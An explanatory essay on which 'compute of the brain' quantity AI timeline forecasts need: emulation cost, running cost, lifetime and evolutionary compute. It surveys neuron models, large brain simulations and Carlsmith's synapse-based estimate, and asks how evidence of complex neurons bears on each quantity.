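# Which brain compute quantity an AI timeline forecast needs, and what complex neurons do to each

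## Four quantities behind the phrase "the compute of the brain"

For several decades, people have used the human brain to forecast advanced artificial intelligence. If computers can perform the brain's tasks at all, some finite amount of computation must be enough. Forecasters estimate that amount, then work out when computers will supply it at a price somebody will pay, which gives a rough date for human-level AI.

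The phrase "the compute of the brain" can refer to four quantities ("compute" means computing power or a quantity of computation). It can mean the computing power needed to simulate the brain's cells in physical detail, or to do what the brain does by any method. It can also mean the computation that goes into one person's growing up, or the computation that all nervous systems together have performed since the earliest animals with neurons. Typical estimates range from 1e13 to 1e41 (1e13 is a 1 followed by thirteen zeros), and they do not all share a unit. Evidence that changes the estimate of one quantity may not change the others.

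A 2021 neuroscience result shows how easily the meanings are confused. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained artificial neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple adjustable arithmetic units, to copy a detailed simulation of one brain cell. The networks needed five to eight layers to do it. Quanta Magazine reported the result for general readers in *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that people had probably been underestimating the computing power of animal brains relative to artificial networks. Nautilus covered the same finding in *Why AI lags behind the human brain in computational power*. Readers could easily infer that human-level AI must be further off than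 forecasters had supposed.

In a long blog post, Dettmers (2015) went through the brain's electrochemical machinery step by step, compared it with deep learning networks, and estimated the brain's overall computational power. He concluded that a technological singularity (a runaway acceleration of progress driven by machine intelligence) was unlikely this century. The shorter argument, which goes straight from the complexity of a single neuron to a later date for AI, skips several of the steps he wrote out.

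Anyone who argues from complex dendrites to a later arrival date for AI has to defend several steps. The size of the network in the 2021 study shows how much one particular tool needs to copy a cell, and another tool may need less. *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* cautions that imitating artificial neurons with models of biological ones might carry a similar overhead, in which case each kind would look extremely complex when measured in units of the other. An AI system also may not need copies of cells at all. A commenter under *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply to Dettmers, thought his analysis became a lot more reasonable with "Whole Brain Emulation" in place of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level ability across the board). Even if the complexity of cells does raise the compute needed to perform the brain's tasks, that is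 the compute for running a finished system, and a forecast also needs the compute for producing one. Turning that second quantity into a date requires further assumptions about how fast computers get cheaper, how fast methods improve and how much money people will spend.

### Neurons and floating point operations

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron receives signals on its dendrites, branches that grow out from the cell body. If the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The far end of the axon splits into many terminals, and each terminal meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a very thin gap. The spike can release chemicals that cross this gap and raise or lower the receiving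 cell's voltage. Modellers often reduce the size of this effect to a single number, the synaptic weight. Experience changes these weights, which is a large part of what neuroscientists mean by learning.

Much of the argument over complex neurons is about the dendrites, the branches that carry signals to the cell body. If dendrites only pass along and add up their inputs, a neuron does little more than compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold. If they also transform the signals on the way, the neuron does a good deal more, and a faithful model of it takes more computation to run.

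Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating point operations. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s, floating point operations per second, is a speed. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker then named Open Philanthropy, put a V100, a data-centre chip selling for roughly $10,000, at about 1e14 FLOP/s. He put Fugaku, a billion-dollar Japanese supercomputer, at about 4e17 FLOP/s.

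"The brain's FLOP/s" always refers to the speed at which a computer would have to calculate to do some job in the brain's place. Using the phrase doesn't imply that neurons carry out floating point operations. Its meaning varies because the job is left unspecified. FLOP/s also leaves out memory and the speed at which data can move around a machine. Carlsmith assumes that both are adequate, but they may not be. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

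### Running a model and training it

Programmers can write a computer's instructions by hand, or they can train a neural network. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* illustrates training with the example of telling cats from dogs. The network starts in a random state. It produces a guess for a labelled photograph, and the training procedure adjusts its internal settings slightly to make the right answer more likely on similar pictures. After enough photographs, the network can tell cats from dogs, and anyone with a copy can use it without repeating the training.

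Each of those training steps involves running the network, so training takes far more compute than a single use. Carlsmith reports that ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A computer that performed 1e10 FLOP/s could classify an image every second but would have needed about 32 years to train the classifier. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played roughly 5 million games against itself in training.

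The distinction between training and running compute is older than modern deep learning. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected big computers "at the factory" to process large training sets and distil the results into programs for robots with far more modest processors. He noted that each animal has to learn for itself, whereas what one machine learns can be copied to any number of others. A forecaster therefore has to consider both training compute, which determines who can afford to create a system and when, and running compute, which determines how many copies can then work and how cheaply.

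### Two rates and two totals

| Quantity | Unit | Question it answers | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation cost | FLOP/s | How fast must a computer be to simulate the brain's neurons in biophysical detail, in real time? | 1e18 to 1e25, and far more if single molecules count |
| Running cost | FLOP/s | What speed is enough to perform the tasks the brain performs, by whatever internal method? | 1e13 to 1e17 |
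| Lifetime compute | FLOP | How much computation does one human brain perform from birth to adulthood? | 1e24 |
| Evolutionary compute | FLOP | How much computation did all nervous systems perform over the history that produced humans? | 1e41 |

The range for emulation cost follows an informal poll at a workshop on whole brain emulation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published the results in 2008, and Carlsmith, who reports the poll, suspects strong selection effects among those who attended. Sandberg and Bostrom's own figures run from 1e15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of neural populations to 1e43 FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of individual molecules. The range for running cost is Carlsmith's. Both totals come from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI means transformative AI, or AI powerful enough to fundamentally change the world's economy and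 way of life.

Emulation cost and running cost are easy to confuse because they share a unit. An analogy from Carlsmith helps separate them. Someone with a supply of bricks wants to bridge a river, and the only bridge nearby is made of steel. The number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel bridge depends on what the bricks are for. If the aim is to get people across, some number of bricks will do, and the arrangement of the steel hardly matters. Replicating every girder and rivet in brick would take many more, and how many would depend on how close a likeness the builder wanted. Emulation cost corresponds to the number of bricks in the replica, and running cost to the number needed to get people across.

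Lifetime and evolutionary compute are totals, whereas the other two quantities are rates. Comparing a total with a rate requires a length of time, so a training run of 1e25 FLOP is neither larger nor smaller than a brain said to run at 1e15 FLOP/s. Cotra likens the brain's rate to the energy an artefact uses while it operates, and lifetime compute to the energy used to manufacture it.

Each total is a rate multiplied by a time. For a lifetime, Cotra multiplies 1e15 FLOP/s by 1e9 seconds, about 32 years, and gets 1e24 FLOP. For evolution, she multiplies 1e25 FLOP/s, a guess at the combined rate of all the nervous systems alive at any one moment, by 1e16 seconds and gets 1e41 FLOP. In the lifetime calculation, ending the education at 18 instead of 32 changes the total by less than a factor of two. The rate is less certain than the time, because either of the two rates in the table could be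 used.

Carlsmith reports 1e21 FLOP/s as Dettmers' figure for the brain, and his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the same number as one that an early version of the neuron study could suggest. At that rate, lifetime compute becomes 1e30 FLOP, a million times Cotra's total, with no change in what a child learns or how. If 1e21 is the rate needed to emulate the brain, the product is the compute needed to simulate a childhood cell by cell. This is a poor estimate of how much computation a machine needs to learn what a child learns, unless the learning depends on the cellular detail. Evolutionary compute has the same ambiguity, and its rate also covers animals of every size, so a finding about one type of cortical cell does not carry over to it in any simple way.

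### From hardware comparisons to training compute

The best-known early forecasts used only a rate. Moravec scaled up from robot vision programs that did roughly the work of the retina, and estimated that matching human behaviour would take about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 1e14 instructions per second. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that. He did not expect anyone to use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, so he forecast when hardware that fast would cost about $1,000. Computer performance then seemed to be doubling every year, and on that trend he expected machines suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s.

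His figure allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, which he wrote was "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". He meant it for efficient programs that imitate what assemblies of a thousand neurons do together. Evidence that single neurons are complicated would therefore not have refuted his estimate, because it did not depend on simulating them.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil put numbers on the same distinction. In a book appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he took 1e16 calculations per second as enough for a functional simulation of all the brain's regions, and about 1e19 as enough to include the important nonlinearities in every neuron and connection. He forecast with the lower figure. His formula for the computing power that $1,000 buys reaches 1e16 around 2023, 1e19 in about 2031, and 1e21 in about 2037. His curve is unusually steep because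 he assumes that the growth rate itself increases. If computing power per dollar instead doubled every two years, a thousandfold higher requirement would add about twenty years. A higher neuron estimate therefore delays a forecast based only on hardware, and the length of the delay depends almost entirely on how fast one thinks computing gets cheaper.

The objection to all such forecasts is that hardware does nothing without software. By 2020 the supercomputer Fugaku exceeded both Moravec's and Kurzweil's preferred figures for the brain, but it gave no one a human-level AI. Both men had considered the problem. Moravec argued that the performance of AI programs tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, and Kurzweil, in Edge's *The Singularity*, called the availability of the software the more controversial part of his case. But neither could express the difficulty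 of the software in the same units as the hardware.

Training, as Carlsmith puts it, turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, so an estimate of training compute partly accounts for what it takes to produce the software. In 2020, Cotra shifted to training compute, asking how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of the day, and when somebody would be able to pay for it. She used the brain's rate of computation to estimate how large the model must be, and lifetime and evolutionary compute as direct guesses at the training compute. She calls quantities used this way biological anchors.

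Training a model can cost far more than the hardware needed to run it. Cotra's central guess was a model that runs on about 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain. At the price Carlsmith quotes, a hundred V100 chips would supply that speed for about a million dollars. Karnofsky, explaining Cotra's forecast to lay readers in 2021, estimated that training a model of that size would cost about a million trillion dollars if each attempt at a task took days, weeks or months of thought. Neither figure depends on the compute needed to emulate a brain. Cotra based her FLOP/s figure on estimates of the compute needed to perform the brain's tasks, so a discovery about the inner workings of neurons can change her forecast only if it persuades somebody that those tasks take more compute.

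## The cost of emulating neurons in biophysical detail

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) uses "emulation" for a model that copies a brain's internal workings and "simulation" for one that only matches the outward results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or lack it, just as the original brain does.

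The cost of an emulation depends almost entirely on the level of detail that its builders choose.

### Neuron models and their costs

A program simulates a neuron by storing numbers that describe the cell's state and recalculating them at every step of simulated time. The compute required, in FLOP/s, is the operations per step times the steps per second times the number of cells. Most estimates start from operation counts that Eugene Izhikevich published in 2004.

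The leaky integrate-and-fire model stores one number, the voltage v. Its rate of change is

v′ = I + k − gv

where I is the incoming current and the constants k and g set the resting voltage and the speed at which charge leaks away. When v crosses a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. One step takes four arithmetic operations and a comparison with the threshold. With steps of a millisecond, that comes to 5,000 FLOP/s per cell, or 5e14 for 1e11 cells. Carlsmith gives a range of 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond for models of this type.

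Real neurons also fire in bursts, or slow down under steady input. Izhikevich's own model reproduces many such patterns by adding a recovery variable, u:

v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I
u′ = a(bv − u)

After each spike the program resets v to a value c and adds d to u. Different choices of a, b, c and d produce different firing patterns. Each step takes 13 operations per cell, so a coarse run of 1e11 cells at one step per millisecond needs about 1e15 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues report that greater accuracy can require hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond for each cell, and that the model's behaviour can change with the step size.

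Nothing in either model corresponds to ion channels, the pores in the membrane that let charged atoms through. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley included them in 1952, in equations that they fitted to the giant axon of the squid:

Cv′ = I − g₁m³h(v − E₁) − g₂n⁴(v − E₂) − g₃(v − E₃)

C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The three terms after I are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a general leak. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each has its own equation, with rates that depend on the voltage. These equations produce the spike without a separate rule for it. The simulation needs steps of about 0.1 milliseconds, and each step takes 120 FLOP. This comes to 1.2e6 FLOP/s per cell and about 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain,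 roughly a hundred times the compute Izhikevich's model needs.

All three models treat the neuron as a single point, so they have no dendrites. A compartmental model divides the cell into pieces, each with its own voltage and channels, and lets current flow between neighbouring pieces. A model needs this structure to represent an electrical event confined to one branch. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, two to five compartments may be enough in many situations, but some models use thousands.

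In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that emulating a brain whose neurons have 10,000 compartments each takes 1.2e18 FLOP/s, using Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 FLOP per compartment. But Izhikevich's figure is FLOP per millisecond, so the total per second is a thousand times higher, about 1e21 FLOP.

In 2011, Etay Hay and colleagues published a detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from the rat cortex. The model is widely used, and Beniaguev's team later trained artificial networks to copy it. A very loose estimate for simulating a whole brain of such cells is 1e24 FLOP/s.

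| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 1e11 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5e3 to 1.3e4 | 5e14 to 1.3e15 |
| Izhikevich | 1.3e4 | 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1.2e6 | 1e17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 6e6 | 6e17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 1.2e10 | 1e21 |
| Detailed pyramidal cell (Hay and colleagues) | 1e13, very loosely | 1e24, very loosely |

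The entries for the simpler models cover only the cell's own equations. The brain also has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and a program that updates each one every millisecond performs 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second. Even at one FLOP per update, the synapses would take at least a hundred times as much compute as 1e11 Izhikevich neurons. Some simulators avoid most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives there.

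### From populations of neurons to single molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom could estimate the computing requirements for eight of the eleven levels on their ladder. For each, they estimated how many things a program would have to track, how many operations each would need per step, and how many steps would make up a second. They then extrapolated price trends to find the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough computing speed. Each result is a range, with the earlier year based on the trend for supercomputers and the later year on the trend for ordinary computers.

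| Level | What the program represents | FLOP/s | Earliest year at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 | 2008 to 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 1e18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | Compartments with ion channels, currents and voltages | 1e22 | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1e25 | 2044 to 2087 |
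| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 1e26 | 2048 to 2093 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 1e27 | 2052 to 2100 |
| 9 | Also where the complexes sit in the cell | 1e30 | 2063 to 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules moving at random | 1e43 | 2111 to 2201 |

These figures are rough. For example, Carlsmith points out an inconsistency at level 4, where 1e15 connections at 10 FLOP each and 1,000 steps per second give 1e19, not 1e18. The jump to 1e43 comes mostly from shorter time steps, since following 1e25 molecules takes 1e15 steps per simulated second, whereas compartments need only 1e4.

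Participants in the workshop's poll were judging what it would take to emulate a particular brain, and most favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, although mature emulations could perhaps run at levels 4 and 5. John Fiala, who proposed the levels, thought that at least level 4 was necessary to capture what is specific to an individual, and that capturing the contributions of ion channels and the chemistry inside cells would probably require level 6 or deeper.

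### The largest simulations so far

In 2005 Izhikevich simulated 1e11 simple neurons with 1e15 synapses on 27 processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days. A year later, a team simulated 22 million neurons of six compartments each on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, and each simulated second took 5,942 seconds.

Researchers have since run networks close to human scale much faster, but with simple neurons. Yamazaki and colleagues used Japan's K supercomputer to simulate a human-scale cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Lu and colleagues built a "Digital Twin Brain" with 86 billion neurons on a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs). Both teams used integrate-and-fire neurons. They derived the wiring from statistics because nobody has mapped a human brain synapse by synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues describe most work at this scale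 as feasibility studies.

The largest recent simulation with detailed neurons covers the cortex of a mouse. Japan's University of Electro-Communications (2025) announced in November that its researchers and the Allen Institute had simulated almost ten million neurons in 86 connected brain regions on the supercomputer Fugaku, modeling each neuron as a tree of compartments. According to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), one second of simulated activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

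| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 1e11 | 1e15 | Simple spiking | 27 processors | 4.2 million |
| Blue Gene cortex model, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | Six compartments | Blue Gene | 5,942 |
| Cerebellum (Yamazaki and colleagues) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | K, 82,944 nodes | 578 |
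| Digital Twin Brain (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | Fugaku | About 32 |

The mouse run can be used to check the paper estimates. Fugaku's speed is about 4e17 FLOP/s, so in the 32 seconds it took to simulate each second, it could perform at most 1.3e19 operations, or about 1e12 for each of the ten million neurons. A brain of 1e11 such neurons would need about 1e23 FLOP/s, which lies between the 1e21 for cells of 10,000 compartments and the 1e24 for the Hay model. The true figure is probably much lower, because large simulations rarely keep a machine's arithmetic units fully busy.

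Memory and the links between processors often limit these programs before arithmetic does. With 16 gigabytes on each GPU, the Digital Twin Brain had less than five bytes available per synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain with fairly simple neurons would take about 1e14 FLOP/s, which a single modern GPU can supply. But the simulation would also need one or two terabytes of memory, and the largest GPU they cite holds 288 gigabytes.

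### Why the estimate has no natural ceiling

The compute needed to emulate a brain depends on how much detail the emulation includes, and there is always a finer mechanism to include. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, an effort to simulate rodent cortex, has estimated that a very detailed simulation of the human brain would take 1e18 FLOP/s and a molecular one about 4e29. Simulating individual atoms already takes too much compute even for studying single ion channels. Such simulations usually cover only billionths of a second or less, whereas many of the processes that matter to a neuron take milliseconds or longer.

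Carlsmith compares this with estimating a computer chip's FLOP/s from its transistors. A V100 has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 clock cycles per second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives an estimate of 2e19 FLOP/s to reproduce the chip, 200,000 times the 1e14 FLOP/s it delivers. Modelling the currents inside each transistor would raise the estimate further, although the chip's computation would be the same.

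Emulators of old computers avoid this cost by reproducing the stored bits and the operations on them, but not the voltages. This works because of what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Small electrical fluctuations in a chip do not change the result of an addition, so an emulator can ignore them and still predict the result exactly. A turbulent fluid has no such separation, since tiny eddies grow and alter the large-scale flow. Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that the brain has a usable cut-off, perhaps at the synapse, where a simple rule might replace the detailed chemistry. If it has none, they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible.

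The chip comparison is persuasive partly because engineers designed the chip and know that only the bits matter. Nobody knows the equivalent for the brain. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor, which they could observe and alter freely. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. A scientist relying on those methods would have trouble showing that transistor physics is irrelevant, even though it is. The V100 example therefore shows that simulating a mechanism can take 200,000 times as much compute as performing its function, but it doesn't establish the ratio for a brain.

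### Who has to prove what

Neuroscientists disagree about what to assume in the meantime. Some start with simple models that have had some success and want evidence before adding detail. Others assume that biological detail matters until someone shows that a simplification is safe.

For Carlsmith's investigation, Open Philanthropy consulted Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*. Larson told Carlsmith that it was still unsettled how far one can simplify, and that given this uncertainty, the default should be the worst-case estimate of compute.

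Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, tends toward the same view. He points out that researchers have no reliable way to measure how a neuron turns a pattern of synaptic inputs into output, so they cannot check whether a simplified model gets it right. Integrate-and-fire models predict real spikes very accurately in some experiments, but those experimenters inject current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites.

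Research on the roundworm gives this side some support. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Larson said in 2020 that no model yet captured even half of the biological behaviour of its nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models with simulated bodies now reproduce some specific behaviours.

It is hard to tell from this whether the models lack detail or lack data. A wiring map leaves out a lot, including which receptors are at each synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. Extra detail makes the shortage worse, because a neuron can have a few dozen of the 200 to 300 known types of ion channel, and each type adds quantities that modelers have to measure or guess. Quite different values for these quantities can produce the same output, so a detailed model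 may match a recording for the wrong reasons.

Carlsmith treats how to do neuroscience and how to predict its results as separate questions. Larson's rule makes sense for someone buying a computer for an emulation, since a machine that is too small ruins the project. It works less well for a forecast, because a forecaster who assumes the worst case for every unknown will get a date that is too late, and the ladder has no obvious worst case below 1e43.

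Larson also suggests that researchers could make progress by emulating one simple nervous system, then removing details until the emulation stops working. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" programme of this kind in roundworms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because their builders will not yet know what they can leave out.

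### Forecasting brain emulation

Emulation cost is the right quantity for forecasting when somebody could run a copy of a brain. Some people who work on AI risk want such a forecast. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the LessWrong forum, considers whether emulations could arrive in time to reduce risks during the development of superintelligence, for instance by increasing the amount of human thinking that people could trust.

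Evidence for complex neurons can push back the dates in forecasts of this kind. A level 4 model has no dendrites, so a finding that dendrites are important to a neuron's computation is a reason to move to level 5, which takes 10,000 times as much compute. That move would delay the million-dollar emulation by 14 years on one of Sandberg and Bostrom's trends (from 2019 to 2033) and by 26 years on the other (from 2042 to 2068).

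Their faster trend has already proved too optimistic, since it implied that a million dollars would buy 1e18 FLOP/s by 2019. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, runs at a little over 1.5e18 FLOP/s, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of a supercomputer at $600 million. At that price, 1e18 FLOP/s still costs about $400 million.

Emulation also requires more than computing speed. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away", and much of the remaining work is mapping the brain. At current speeds, imaging every synapse in one human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel.

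## The cost of matching what the brain does

A machine that only has to do the brain's tasks can work in any way, unlike an emulation. To estimate how much compute such a machine needs to run, Carlsmith looked for a number of FLOP/s large enough that, for any task a human brain can perform, some program running at that speed could also perform it.

He defines a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, producing code that solves it. Another is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review about as good as an average reviewer's. If a task also needs a body, the computer only has to supply the brain's part. Consciousness and personal identity matter only as far as they affect the outputs. The standard is one ordinary brain, so the computer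 doesn't have to combine the talents of all humans.

### Sufficient, minimum and equivalent budgets

Carlsmith's comparison with bridges also shows that studying the brain can tell us how much compute is enough to match what it does, but not the minimum needed. If the only bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge. The minimum may be far lower, since its builders may have wasted bricks, and finding it would take a theory of how efficient bridges can be. If the old bridge is made of steel, the builder of a brick bridge also has to estimate how many bricks would replace the steel, and a generous conversion raises the estimate.

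As with the steel bridge, studying the brain may show that some number of FLOP/s is sufficient, but the minimum depends on the best possible algorithms, and neuroscience provides little evidence about those. The minimum also depends on the machine's other resources. With an enormous memory, a program could look up a stored response to every possible input and do almost no calculation. Carlsmith rules this out by assuming that memory is adequate but not unrealistically abundant.

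Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thinks the minimum compute needed for the brain's full range of tasks may not be very far below what the brain uses. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he argues that the brain can perform so many tasks, on so many different inputs, that for at least one combination its method probably uses a large part of its resources and comes within a factor of ten or a hundred of the best possible efficiency. Enough compute for every task must be enough for that one too. He points out that computers of the 1960s already ran some algorithms, such as those for sorting, that were close to optimal. But the tasks at which the brain is hardest to beat may not be ones that anybody wants an AI to do, and the minimum for a narrower set of tasks could still be much lower.

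People also talk about the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, which has a single correct value only if they say how closely the program must resemble a brain. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with the video game *Donkey Kong* running on a 6502 microprocessor. A program that plays the game the way the chip does could copy the chip's transistors, its logic gates or only its overall architecture, and each choice requires a different number of FLOP/s.

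Christiano suggests testing any definition of equivalence on a chip that actually performs FLOPs. The definition should give the number that the chip performs, which for a V100 is 1e14 per second. A definition that requires a copy of every transistor fails because it gives a far higher number. The problem with a very loose definition is that it brings back the question of the minimum compute needed. If a "brain-like" program only has to divide its work between two hemispheres as the brain does, for example, a programmer can use the most efficient method available for everything else.

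The most useful figure for a forecaster would be the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to perform these tasks will use. That could be higher than a sufficient budget. A budget is sufficient if a suitable program exists that runs within it, but engineers may find a wasteful program long before an efficient one.

### Matching a neuron, a circuit or the whole brain

A program can match the brain's inputs and outputs at three levels. To match each neuron, it must turn the signals that the neuron receives into the signals that the neuron would send. It can ignore the chemistry inside the cell, but it still needs a model for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons. To match a circuit, it must turn the signals entering a group of neurons into the signals that the group would send out, by any method. To match the whole brain, it only has to turn sensory input into suitable instructions to the muscles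 or, for many tasks, turn one piece of text into another.

A neuron's output can be much simpler than the machinery that produces it. For example, one locust neuron helps the insect avoid collisions. Researchers think the electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body amounts to taking logarithms, multiplying and adding. If so, a program could do the arithmetic directly, without simulating electrical currents.

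A circuit may allow a bigger saving in compute. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and related animals produce rhythms that control the muscles there. Carlsmith suggests that a program might generate these rhythms without modelling neurons. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies the circuit, told him that its biological mechanisms also help it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most computational models fail to capture. A program that only reproduced the rhythms would therefore leave out part of what the circuit does. Researchers can't tell whether a shortcut works until they know what the circuit does, and they don't know this for most parts of the brain.

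A model that matches every neuron closely enough, along with any signals that bypass the neurons, also matches every circuit and the whole brain. The reverse isn't true, since a program can produce the right behaviour without any part that corresponds to a neuron. The minimum compute needed to match the whole brain is therefore no more than the minimum for matching every circuit, which is no more than the minimum for matching every neuron.

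AI only needs the whole-brain match. Someone who asks for working code or a review of a paper doesn't benefit if the machine's internal signals resemble a person's. Even a whole-brain match is stricter than necessary if it means imitating a particular person's answers, because many answers can be equally good.

Evidence about single neurons affects an estimate of the compute needed to match what the brain does only if the forecaster models the brain neuron by neuron. This approach doesn't require knowing what the circuits do, but it raises the question of how accurate the model must be. A real neuron often responds differently to the same stimulus, and neuroscientists disagree about when the exact timing of spikes matters and when only their average rate does. Carlsmith compares predicting spikes with predicting speech. A model could get the common sounds, changes of volume and turn-taking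 of a conversation right without producing a meaningful sentence. It could also say "greetings" where the speaker said "hello" without losing anything important. A model may therefore score well at predicting spikes despite an important failure, or score poorly because of differences that don't affect behaviour.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate that goes neuron by neuron. He calls this the mechanistic method. Its guiding idea is that a process inside a cell can affect how a task turns out only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest. The total cost is then

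FLOP/s for standard neuron signalling + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other kinds of signal

Standard signalling includes the effect of each spike at a synapse and the process that determines whether each neuron fires. The estimate starts with the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses.

Carlsmith next needs the average number of spikes that reach a synapse each second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates used about that rate as the average. Peter Lennie's 2003 study of the brain's energy use makes such a high average very unlikely. Lennie calculated that 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would take more than the whole body does. His estimate for the cortex was 0.16 spikes per second. Recordings often give higher rates, but they may leave out neurons that rarely fire. Carlsmith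 uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.

The last step is to estimate the number of FLOPs each arriving spike requires. In the simplest case, a program adds the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one FLOP. The numbers needn't be very precise. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers.

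In real synapses, channels open and close over time, so the effect of a spike builds up and fades. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs for this. Synapses are also unreliable, because an arriving spike releases each packet of chemicals only with some probability. Christiano expects this to add little, since drawing a suitable random number for a synapse with ten packets should take about as much energy as a single FLOP. Carlsmith sets his upper figure at 100 FLOPs per spike to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave room for anything else he may have missed.

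| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes arriving at synapses per second | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOPs per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e17 |

Firing decisions take roughly as much compute as synapses, because two differences roughly cancel. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but programs often recalculate each neuron's state a thousand times a second or more, whereas in this calculation a synapse needs no compute until a spike arrives. Carlsmith's range for firing decisions is again 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, with a bare threshold rule at the low end and the single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model at the high end.

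Matching what the brain does could take less compute if programs recalculated less often. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano expects a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculate all its spikes at once. The brain's many loops complicate this, because a neuron's spikes can affect its own later inputs. But the program could always collect inputs for at least as long as a spike takes to travel to the next cell.

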